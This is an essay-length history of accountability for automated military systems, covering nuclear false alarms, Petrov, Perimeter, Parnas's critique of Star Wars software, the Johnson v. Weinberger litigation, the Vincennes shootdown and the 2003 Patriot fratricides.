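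Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attack happens once in 1,000 years on average, that the sensors would certainly detect it, and that there are ten serious false alarms a year. In 1,000 years, officers would see 10,000 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm would be real about once in 10,000 times. An officer who called every alarm false would be right almost every time but would miss the real attack.

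The officers' success in 1979 and 1980 is therefore weak evidence that they could have recognised an attack. Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether the controllers, who seemed rather confused after identifying the June data as false, could have coped with a real attack that followed a stream of bad data.

A second sensor helps a great deal. If a radar confirmed 99 per cent of real attacks and one in 1,000 false alarms, it would confirm ten of the 10,000 false alarms, and a confirmed alarm would be real about 9 per cent of the time. This assumes the two sensors fail independently. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, had called the chance of two different systems giving matching false alarms "infinitesimal". The separate sensors exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, but a president facing a submarine attack might have to decide before data from a second sensor arrived.

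The odds also change in a crisis. If an attack becomes 100 times more likely, an alarm with no confirmation is real about one time in 100. Somebody must estimate how likely an attack is, and misjudging Soviet intentions could mislead an officer as badly as a faulty chip. Soviet officers had the same problem in 1983, when they had to interpret American intentions.

### Stanislav Petrov

Relations between the superpowers were very bad in 1983. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. A later American intelligence review, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger".

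Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more, and it rated the information as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. Operators could not see a missile on the satellite's images. Some minutes later the ground radars had still detected nothing, which confirmed his judgement. The most common explanation is that the satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

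Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not filling in the operations log during the alarm. He received no reward, moved to a less sensitive post and retired early. He later said that rewarding him would have required the army to punish the people responsible for the satellite system, who included influential scientists.

Petrov deserves credit, but the evidence does not establish the usual claim that he prevented a nuclear war. His report was one step in a chain that led through the general staff to the political leadership. The National Security Archive finds no definitive information on the role of launch on warning in Soviet policy. Blair has argued that launch on warning became central as Soviet warning systems improved, but Pavel Podvig, a historian of Soviet nuclear forces, denies that the Soviet Union had such a posture. A different report from Petrov would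 have made a launch more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

Petrov told interviewers that he had never been completely sure that the alarm was false and had put the odds at about even. He told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to obey orders, and that he thought his civilian education had helped him. The Soviet Union was therefore relying on who happened to be on duty. If the missiles had been real, his superiors could have blamed him for dismissing a warning that the computer rated as reliable.

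### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a system that would not depend on such a person. His "doomsday machine" could destroy all human life, and a computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Kahn wrote that a planner might want a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine seemed to do very well on the first five, provided that nobody had made a mistake in its program. Kahn rejected it because it was not controllable. If deterrence failed even once, the machine would kill everyone, and no one would be able to intervene.

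Such a machine would act without giving anyone an order, so nobody could refuse one. Whoever chose the number of bombs, here five, would have made the decision in advance, as in Wiener's war game.

The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system with some of these features, because it feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Most accounts say Perimeter entered service in 1985. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch special rockets under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the leadership. The rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

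Much of this comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, because Russia has released few documents. Accounts differ mainly on how much was automatic. Some describe a "dead hand" that could launch with nobody left alive. The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but rejected it and chose one with a human crew. His account is better supported, though it does not settle how much freedom the crew had. If their orders were to launch whenever the conditions were met, they were formally in the loop but had little to decide. They would also have been cut off from anyone who could tell them that a sensor was wrong.

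Blair was uneasy that Perimeter put launch orders in the hands of a few people "with so much automation". Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders sure of retaliation after their deaths could wait to see whether a warning was true. This is a serious argument, since Perimeter was meant to act after nuclear explosions, while launch on warning acts before them. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American attack as Kahn's machine was supposed to.

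### Major Hering's question

American launch crews were also at the end of a chain, but they had an order to check. They could use the codes to confirm that it came from the proper authority, but not whether the president was sane, had good evidence of an attack, or had given a lawful order.

In late 1973, Major Harold Hering was training as a Minuteman launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He had served for about 20 years and flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam. He asked his instructors how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president, and wanted to be sure that any order he carried out was lawful. The Air Force removed him from the course. In its view, a launch officer did not need to know whether the order was lawful. Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being. A board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable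 qualities of leadership, and he left the service in 1975 after losing his appeal. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who publicised the case, reports that Hering later drove trucks for a living.

The Air Force had practical reasons for its position. A crew has about two minutes and cannot see the satellite data, so it cannot easily judge whether a war is justified. If crews routinely demanded reasons, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate. But Hering had asked about the checks on the president. The Air Force could have explained them, or admitted that there were few, without letting each crew decide whether to launch.

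His removal also affects how far a crew could be blamed. An officer who launches on a properly coded but insane order has control, since he can refuse to turn the key, but he lacks the knowledge to see that he should. Because his superiors decided to withhold that knowledge, they would bear much of the responsibility for his ignorance. Some would remain with him if he had wondered about the question and chosen not to ask it.

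Errors can also occur as orders pass down the chain of command. Blair knew of an exercise in which the headquarters of the American strategic forces mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

### Blaming the system or the officers

Hart and Goldwater thought that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the machines' errors. Brown drew a similar conclusion from the November alarm, and in June he told Carter that human safeguards left no chance of irretrievable action. On this view, officers are the last defence against faulty equipment, and one can reasonably praise or blame them for their performance.

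The sociologist Charles Perrow disputed this way of thinking in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which began from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. He argued that the parts of some technologies interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and are so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before people understand it. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because the design will sooner or later produce them, however careful the staff. Perrow noted that inquiries usually blame the operator, who had to act on information that made sense only afterwards.

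Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Operators were running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and confused the two. Officers learned the warning was false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. In 1979, test data again entered the live system. Sagan thought organisations learn poorly from such events because officials prefer to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual. He also pointed out that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

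Details of the June alarm support Perrow. The false numbers travelled in a message that NORAD sent to make the system safer. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and assure everyone that there was no attack. But such a conference also triggered precautions, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

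Still, people had designed this system, and they could have found some of its faults without hindsight. Somebody chose a test message that differed from a real warning only in its numbers, and somebody accepted a command post whose staff could not see the messages it sent. Thompson wanted named people to answer for decisions like these. False data were a familiar problem after Thule and the November alarm, so the designers should have prepared for them, even if, as Perrow could reply, no designer could have foreseen how these choices would combine with one bad chip.

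It would have been hard to identify the people responsible for the warning system's failures. Hart and Goldwater found that three Air Force commands jointly managed the system and a fourth developed its equipment, and they recommended putting its resources under one commander. They also complained that NORAD had to buy its computers under the same rules that applied to payroll computers, so that a system conceived in 1968 came into use only in 1979. *What Went Wrong*, an official inquiry into the failures, found that NORAD had to use standard military computers and software that did not meet its needs. NORAD officers could truthfully say that officials elsewhere had chosen the computers that failed.

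Sagan is right that punishing the person at the console would not have fixed any of this, and it might have encouraged others to hide mistakes. But if people blame only the system, the officials who control its budget and design have little reason to fix it quickly. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, attributed the false alarms to a faulty chip and lax testing. Five years after those alarms, the auditors found that the system still used incompatible computers and that its central command post was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply.

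## 1972 to 1996: computer scientists and a court on who answers for military software

Hart, Goldwater and the auditors had examined one warning system and the offices that ran it. Some computer scientists thought the problem came from the way people write large programs, and that this made it hard for anyone to answer for a military decision based on one.

### Programs without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum taught computer science at MIT. *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985) credits him with the first computerised banking system and with ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist. People's reaction to ELIZA led him to write a best-selling book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), but he had already published his argument about military software.

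*On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) contrasted Mathlab, a program that could do a good deal of applied mathematics, with many of the programs that governments and armed forces relied on. Mathlab rested on explicit theories, so unless there was a programming error, a user who thought an answer was wrong disagreed with a mathematical theory and could argue about it. The government and military programs had no such theories behind them. Their programmers had strung techniques together until the result worked. Weizenbaum's examples were the target-selection systems of the Vietnam War and the Pentagon's war games.

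Teams wrote these programs over many years. By the time anyone used them, most of the original programmers had left, and no person or small group understood the whole. Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's warning that people might understand a machine only after it had finished its task, and he thought this had happened. Decisions therefore followed rules that nobody could state. Nobody could safely change the rules either, because a substantial change to a program that no one understands will probably break it.

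An invented case shows how this could happen. One programmer writes a program that gives a hamlet points for every ambush within five kilometres. Two years later, another adds points for each informer's report. A third fixes a crash by having the program treat a missing report as a hostile one. A hamlet then crosses the threshold for bombing because a clerk was ill and filed no report. The officer sees only the word "hostile", and none of the programmers could tell him why the hamlet got that rating. In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that officers in Vietnam had no idea what went on inside their computers, yet the computers' output effectively determined which hamlets to bomb and which areas held enough guerrillas to become free-fire zones.

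Such an officer cannot justify the bombing, because he doesn't know the reasons for it. He is also unlikely to think of the decision as his own. Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. He thought the Pentagon's systems had no authors in this sense, and concluded that responsibility had "altogether evaporated".

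Taken literally, that conflicts with the end of the same article, where Weizenbaum holds computer scientists responsible for what they do and calls "if I don't do it, someone else will" a thoroughly immoral position. The two passages are consistent if the first means that accountability disappears. On that reading, no one can explain the decision, but people are still to blame for building or adopting a system that nobody could explain. *The Limits of Computation* describes Weizenbaum's remedy as limiting the tasks that people give to computers.

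He gave no details of how the target-selection programs worked, so readers had to take his word that they were so obscure. A good reply to him is that tests can give people some reason to trust a program they don't understand, but only if they can test it in something like the conditions in which they will use it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen what it did. An army could send patrols to 100 of the hamlets that its program selected. If 90 of them held guerrillas, the officer would have some reason to trust the program, although he would know that it was wrong about one hamlet in ten.

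### The missile-defence panel

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles obsolete. His Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed Star Wars, was to detect Soviet missiles in flight, distinguish warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads. Computers would have to run most of the battle. In 1985 the initiative's managers set up a panel to advise on the computing and paid its members $1,000 a day.

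David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the US Navy for years and had no objection to military work, resigned from the panel on 28 June. He believed nobody could write software for this purpose that the country would have reason to trust. He explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

Programmers need to know what their program has to do. Here they would have to write rules for telling warheads from decoys, but Soviet engineers had designed the decoys and could redesign them once they learned how the defence worked. The programmers also could not know which satellites and communication links would survive the first minutes of an attack.

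No one could test the system realistically without a nuclear war, either. Parnas thought that software needs realistic tests more than other engineering products do. A bridge that carries a heavy lorry will carry a lighter one, but a tiny change in a program's input can send it down a path that no tester has tried. A program with just 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all, so engineers test a sample. To be 95 per cent confident that a system would fail in fewer than one war in 100, they would need about 300 successful realistic trials in a row, and for missile defence they could hold none.

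Parnas also knew that military software becomes reliable through people using it, finding the faults and correcting them. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to fix programs, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war would last only 30 to 90 minutes, so nobody could correct the program during it.

The rest of the panel, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985 and accepted part of this criticism. It found that contractors were designing the sensors and weapons first and leaving the software until later, which it considered wrong for missile defence. But it judged the software feasible with technology that could be ready within several years, provided designers chose a loosely coordinated system. In such a system, groups of satellites would fight largely on their own and exchange little information.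 Each group's program would be simpler, engineers could test a few groups and infer how all of them would perform, and a failure in one group would not spread to others.

That inference depends on the groups failing independently. If ten groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, all ten fail together about once in 10 billion times. If they all run the same program and the 10 per cent is the chance of a flaw in it, all ten fail together one time in ten. A new Soviet decoy would cause this kind of shared failure, because it would deceive every group in the same way. Loose coordination protects well against broken satellites and lost links but does little about requirements that nobody knows.

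The two sides also had different standards of success. The Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger and 'Star Wars'* (1985) records a July 1985 letter to a newspaper from a computer pioneer who belonged to the campaign group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The letter said that the defence depended critically on fully reliable software. Parnas asked for somewhat less. He wanted good reason to believe that the system would not fail catastrophically the first time it was needed. He assumed that the country would rely on it instead of the threat to retaliate, as Reagan's speech implied. The Eastport group could tolerate more failures, since a defence that stopped many missiles might still deter an attack. It also assumed that simulations and small tests would resemble a real attack. Parnas seems right about the system Reagan had promised, and less clearly right about a partial defence.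 The United States never built the full system, so experience has not settled the matter.

Parnas wrote later that the scientists he consulted had not disputed his technical conclusions. They told him that the money would advance computer science, that the government had already decided, and that his resignation would not stop the programme. They were right about his resignation, but Weizenbaum and Thompson had both rejected that excuse. Parnas thought professionals were responsible for their own actions whatever their employer had decided, and had to make sure they were solving the real problem. After his essays, an official who bought the software could not easily claim that nobody had warned him of the risk.

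### *Johnson v. Weinberger*

Unlike Parnas, who refused to help with a system that did not yet exist, Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, objected to how the United States might use its existing missiles. With the backing of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, he sued Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, and asked a federal court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. The district court dismissed his suit on 18 July 1984. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the judge said that it raised "political issues" that courts are not competent to decide.

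Three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1985) heard Johnson's appeal on 10 July 1985, less than two weeks after Parnas resigned. An unofficial transcript preserves the argument. Johnson defined launch on warning broadly, as any set of procedures that might lead to a retaliatory nuclear launch after an electronic warning but before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, cited Hart and Goldwater's figures on false alerts and made two constitutional claims.

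The first claim was that only Congress can declare war, and a launch on a false warning would start a nuclear war before Congress could meet. The second was that the Constitution gives command of the armed forces to the president, who may not hand his discretion to a computer. Brisson said that Congress could fix the first problem by approving the arrangement, but not the second. She conceded that neither claim would apply once a war had begun, or to weapons that only intercept missiles. Johnson's suit therefore did not challenge the automated defence that troubled Parnas.

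One of the judges restated the theory more forcefully than Brisson had. He suggested that if a computer would decide to strike, then installing the system was a decision to fight a nuclear war if certain events occurred, and the president had made that decision without Congress. Wiener had reasoned similarly about people who hand a choice to a machine. But the judge also assumed that no human would take part in the launch, which the known procedures do not support. Johnson's case was more plausible in a weaker form, in which the president formally decides but has too little time and information to do more than agree.

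John Penrose, for the government, told the court that it had to decide only whether launch on warning was a matter for the courts, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He relied on *Baker v. Carr* (1962), in which the Supreme Court had listed the signs of a "political question". These include the Constitution giving the matter to Congress or the president, and judges having no workable standard for deciding it. When Penrose also argued that a president may commit forces to conflicts that are limited in time, as a missile launch would be, a judge replied that it would be "very limited in time for everyone".

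The judges pressed Johnson's side too. One asked whether, if foreign bombers had been over American soil in about 1940, a president would have had to convene Congress before shooting at them or striking the airfield they came from. Penrose said no. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in the judge's example somebody had already identified the aircraft as bombers, whereas Johnson objected to a launch before anyone could be sure that the missiles existed. Penrose had a better argument when he used the example of a missile fired from a submarine off Washington, which might land within three minutes. He said that if the Constitution required confirmation first, the government could not prepare any response that might deter such an attack.

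The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 for a different reason. It found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts may not give advisory opinions about policies that might never exist. Brisson had been vague on this point at the hearing, saying that the capability existed but admitting that Johnson might need to amend his complaint.

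The American war plan already contained its "launch under attack" option, but the plan was secret, so Johnson could not prove what was in it. His definition covered procedures under which a launch "may occur", so it would have covered the option. The court might still have replied that a president who can decline an option has delegated nothing. Brisson hoped that a ruling in his favour would encourage members of the armed forces to testify about their orders. That might have helped officers who shared Major Hering's worry.

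Johnson sued again, this time alleging that the government was actually implementing launch on warning. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him in 1988, in an opinion by Judge Beezer. In 2015, a federal court in California cited that ruling for the principle that people cannot sue over an injury they share with all mankind. That principle makes a nuclear policy harder to challenge in court the more people it endangers.

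Other judges were equally reluctant. In *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1985), opponents of cruise missiles lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit after a lower court held that judges had no manageable standards for reviewing where the government puts its missiles. None of these courts declared launch on warning lawful, and none decided how much a president must know, or how long he must have to think, before a launch counts as his decision. Penrose conceded that a court could rule on an unlawful war if a case presented the right facts, but in a nuclear war there would be no time for a hearing once those facts existed.

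### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers that often keep people from having to answer for harm done by computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Her main examples were civilian, such as the Therac-25 radiation machine, but all four barriers also occur in the armed forces.

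Nissenbaum thought that software made Thompson's problem of many hands worse, because programmers build new systems from parts that strangers wrote for other purposes. The American warning system was an extreme case. According to a summary on The IT Law Wiki, auditors found in 1986 that computers at NORAD and three other command centres did not process and display warnings identically. If two centres gave a president conflicting accounts of an attack, the staff at each could say that their equipment had worked as designed.

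Bugs are a barrier to accountability when people regard them as something nobody could have prevented. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot air-defence battery failed to engage it. In 1992, Congress's auditors traced the failure to the battery's clock, which counted tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact value in binary arithmetic, so the computer cut each one short by about a ten-millionth of a second. After about 100 hours of running, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the computer was looking for it in the wrong place.

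The Army's handling of the rounding error is harder to excuse than the error itself, which any programmer might have made. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli crews had reported that the Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous use. The Army then warned its own crews about "very long" running times but did not tell them how long that was, although restarting the computer would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Blaming the deaths on a bug hides these choices, which particular people made.

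The third barrier is the habit of blaming the computer. Schaefer (1981), in *‘Launch On Warning’*, observed that "It's a computer problem" was becoming the standard answer to complaints about bills. Weizenbaum's book gives a military example from 1969 and 1970, when American bombers secretly attacked Cambodia while official records placed the raids in South Vietnam. Officers had arranged for the computers to hold false reports, but when senators investigated in 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that the military had become "slaves to these damned computers".

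Nissenbaum thought this excuse was tempting because computers now do work that people used to do, and so seem able to take the blame for it too. When officials want to buy a system, however, they may argue that it is more reliable than a person. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* describes how planners answer objections to launch on warning by proposing to replace a fallible person with a machine they believe to be infallible. An official who argued for a machine on the grounds that it was reliable has little basis for blaming it later.

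Under the last barrier, ownership without liability, companies claim full property rights in their software but use licences to disclaim responsibility for what it does. The courts have also protected military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer, arguing that he could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards and the water held it shut. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. The majority feared that contractors would otherwise refuse such work or charge the taxpayer for the risk.

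The ruling concerned a hatch, but the same defence is available to the makers of military software. By July 1991 the RISKS-FORUM Digest (1991), an online bulletin about computer failures, listed a report of a pending lawsuit over the Patriot at Dhahran, and the plaintiffs in any such suit had to contend with *Boyle*. Nissenbaum, by contrast, proposed that producers of some kinds of software should pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove negligence, which would give them a reason to look for faults. The rule in *Boyle* gives contractors less reason to look, because they have to warn only of dangers they actually know about.

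## 1988 to 2003: automated air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft

A Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to engage an incoming missile, but air-defence crews have also fired at aircraft that posed no threat. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Official inquiries later compared what the computers had displayed with what the crews believed.

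### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

*Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their type. The crew had to infer the type from an aircraft's course, speed and altitude, and from its transponder's replies to coded radio signals sent by the ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) system.

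That morning the cruiser, under Captain Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats after some of them had fired at its helicopter. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. Its civil air route crossed the battle. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), his report, reconstructs the flight largely from Aegis recordings.

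| Local time | Distance from the ship | Altitude in the Aegis data | Events on *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 87 km | Taking off | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 81 km | 2,500 feet | The crew has an airline timetable to hand; radio warnings begin a minute later |
| 10:20 | 63 km | 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports an F-14 fighter; one of the ship's two guns jams |
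| 10:21 | 54 km | 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 37 km | 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 30 km | 11,230 feet | Crewmen report that the aircraft is descending, and Rogers decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 19 km | 12,950 feet | Two missiles leave the ship and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

Rogers was in the loop when Aegis fired. The missile supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order and pressed a button to authorise firing, and Rogers turned a key. The released report has a heading for the automatic rules in force but no description of them.

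### The fighter and the dive

The airliner transmitted only a civil code, and Aegis recorded no other. But the identification supervisor saw a code that Iranian F-14s used. He was reading a separate device that requests codes from aircraft at a chosen distance. He had set it to the airliner's position at take-off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards him. The device was therefore probably still requesting codes from the airfield, where a parked military aircraft could have replied. It did not follow a moving track automatically, and Fogarty asked the Navy to look into changing that.

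The reported dive is harder to explain. Aegis recorded a steady climb from take-off to impact, but a petty officer kept telling his superiors that the aircraft was descending, although his own console must have shown the opposite. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts evidence to fit what he expects. Fogarty also thought the man might have read out distances that his listeners took for altitudes. At 12 nautical miles the airliner was at about 12,000 feet, so its distance could have passed for its altitude, and the distance was falling as it approached.

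The crew had some reason to expect a fighter. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and two were airliners. But these figures cover only aircraft that crews already thought suspicious. Ten civil flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday, and the Navy had sent its ships a timetable that included Flight 655. One officer jumped up and called out that the approaching aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

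The captain of USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He considered that its course would take it past his ship, that F-14s had limited ability to attack ships, and that no radar signals were coming from it. Two of his crew had identified it as a pilgrim flight. His judgement suggests that the mistake was avoidable, but his decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not fighting gunboats.

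Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, but he and his superiors criticised parts of the design. The large screens that Rogers watched could not show altitude, which appeared only on small consoles. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, and the officer's replacement had not finished qualifying for the post. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought this had removed a check on the reports from subordinates.

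Without the recordings, the inquiry would have had little but the memories of men who sincerely believed that they had seen the aircraft dive. *Vincennes* first reported that it had shot down an F-14, and later that day put its altitude at 7,800 feet and descending. That was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell toward the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists similar errors in the first public account by Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had also placed the airliner outside its air corridor.

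### A censure withdrawn and a settlement paid

Fogarty named four officers as parties to his inquiry, including Rogers and the admiral who had agreed to the engagement. He found no negligence by anyone in the Navy and recommended no discipline. Crist agreed about Rogers but sent a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer beside Rogers. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies him as Commander Lustig. The officer had passed on the reports of a dive without looking at the console directly in front of him, and testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who made them.

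Crowe recommended cancelling the letter, and the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn on 19 August 1988. In a statement that day, the White House called the accident "ultimately the result of the conflict between Iran and Iraq" (Reagan Library, 1988). Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his service as the ship's captain.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was diving might have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer. In Crowe's view, the crew would have assumed it was hostile even without the F-14 label.

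If Crist was right, checking a console might have saved 290 people, and a private letter was a very mild response to the failure to check. But correct data would have made no difference if Crowe was right, and the people to question would be those who wrote the rules for unidentified aircraft and those who sent the ship to fight beneath an air route. Crowe defended the decision to send the ship.

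Crowe held Iran principally responsible because it started the gunfight and let an airliner fly into it. He called the airliner's failure to answer the warnings significantly negligent. Fogarty, however, thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. On the military frequency, *Vincennes* had been addressing an "Iranian F-14".

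Iran went to the International Civil Aviation Organization and then, unhappy with its response, sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). The two governments settled on 9 February 1996. Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The agreement notes that the United States had expressed "deep regret" over the deaths, but it contains no admission of fault and bars anyone from treating it as a precedent.

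The other $70 million was part of a wider deal that also settled Iranian claims over frozen bank accounts and other assets. In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996), the tribunal's Iranian members wrote that most of the total was evidently for the airliner case. Since $61.8 million is just under half, they seem to have counted some of the other money too. The International Court of Justice removed the case from its list on 22 February 1996 without deciding whether the United States had broken the law of state responsibility.

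### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In 2003 Patriot crews' main task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the crew's screen indicated that a missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both airmen.

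The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found faults at nearly every stage:

- Programmers had based the computer's criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in the world, so they were broad enough to cover a descending Tornado. The board wanted narrower criteria that matched Iraq's weapons.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed.
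- The battery had gone to war while its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only by radio through another battery, and it saw little of the wider air picture.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, probably through a power fault that the cockpit did not display. A simpler code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified it, but nobody had loaded that code into the Patriot.

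The board called this battery "autonomous", meaning it was working without full links to headquarters. The crew was formally in the loop, and the computer did not choose to fire by itself.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had mistaken it for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. More than 20 months later, Central Command published only a summary, without explaining which procedures the soldiers had violated, so outsiders know much less about this case than about the Tornado.

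A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns. It found that the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, which made it a poor match for this war. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With 60 batteries watching those flights, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. A system that misclassifies one in a million would produce, on average, three false targets in three million observations. The task force described Patriots engaging 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft.

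The task force judged the missile defence a substantial success because the Iraqi missiles had caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. It was much harsher about the encrypted IFF, which had already performed badly in many training exercises. The members were puzzled that nobody had ever been determined enough to fix it.

Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command's investigators found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The same day, the junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The published British findings contain no mention of payment to the families and no accusation that the United States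 broke the law.

White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished either. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he said in a news report kept in the AI Incident Database. His view of the soldiers is reasonable, but it does not excuse the officials who had seen the IFF system fail in exercises.

### What the person in the loop could know

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone, whereas the Patriot crew relied on their computer and killed two allies. The first case suggests that officers should trust the system, and the second that they should doubt it. An officer with no other evidence cannot tell whether the display is correct, and so cannot know which lesson applies.

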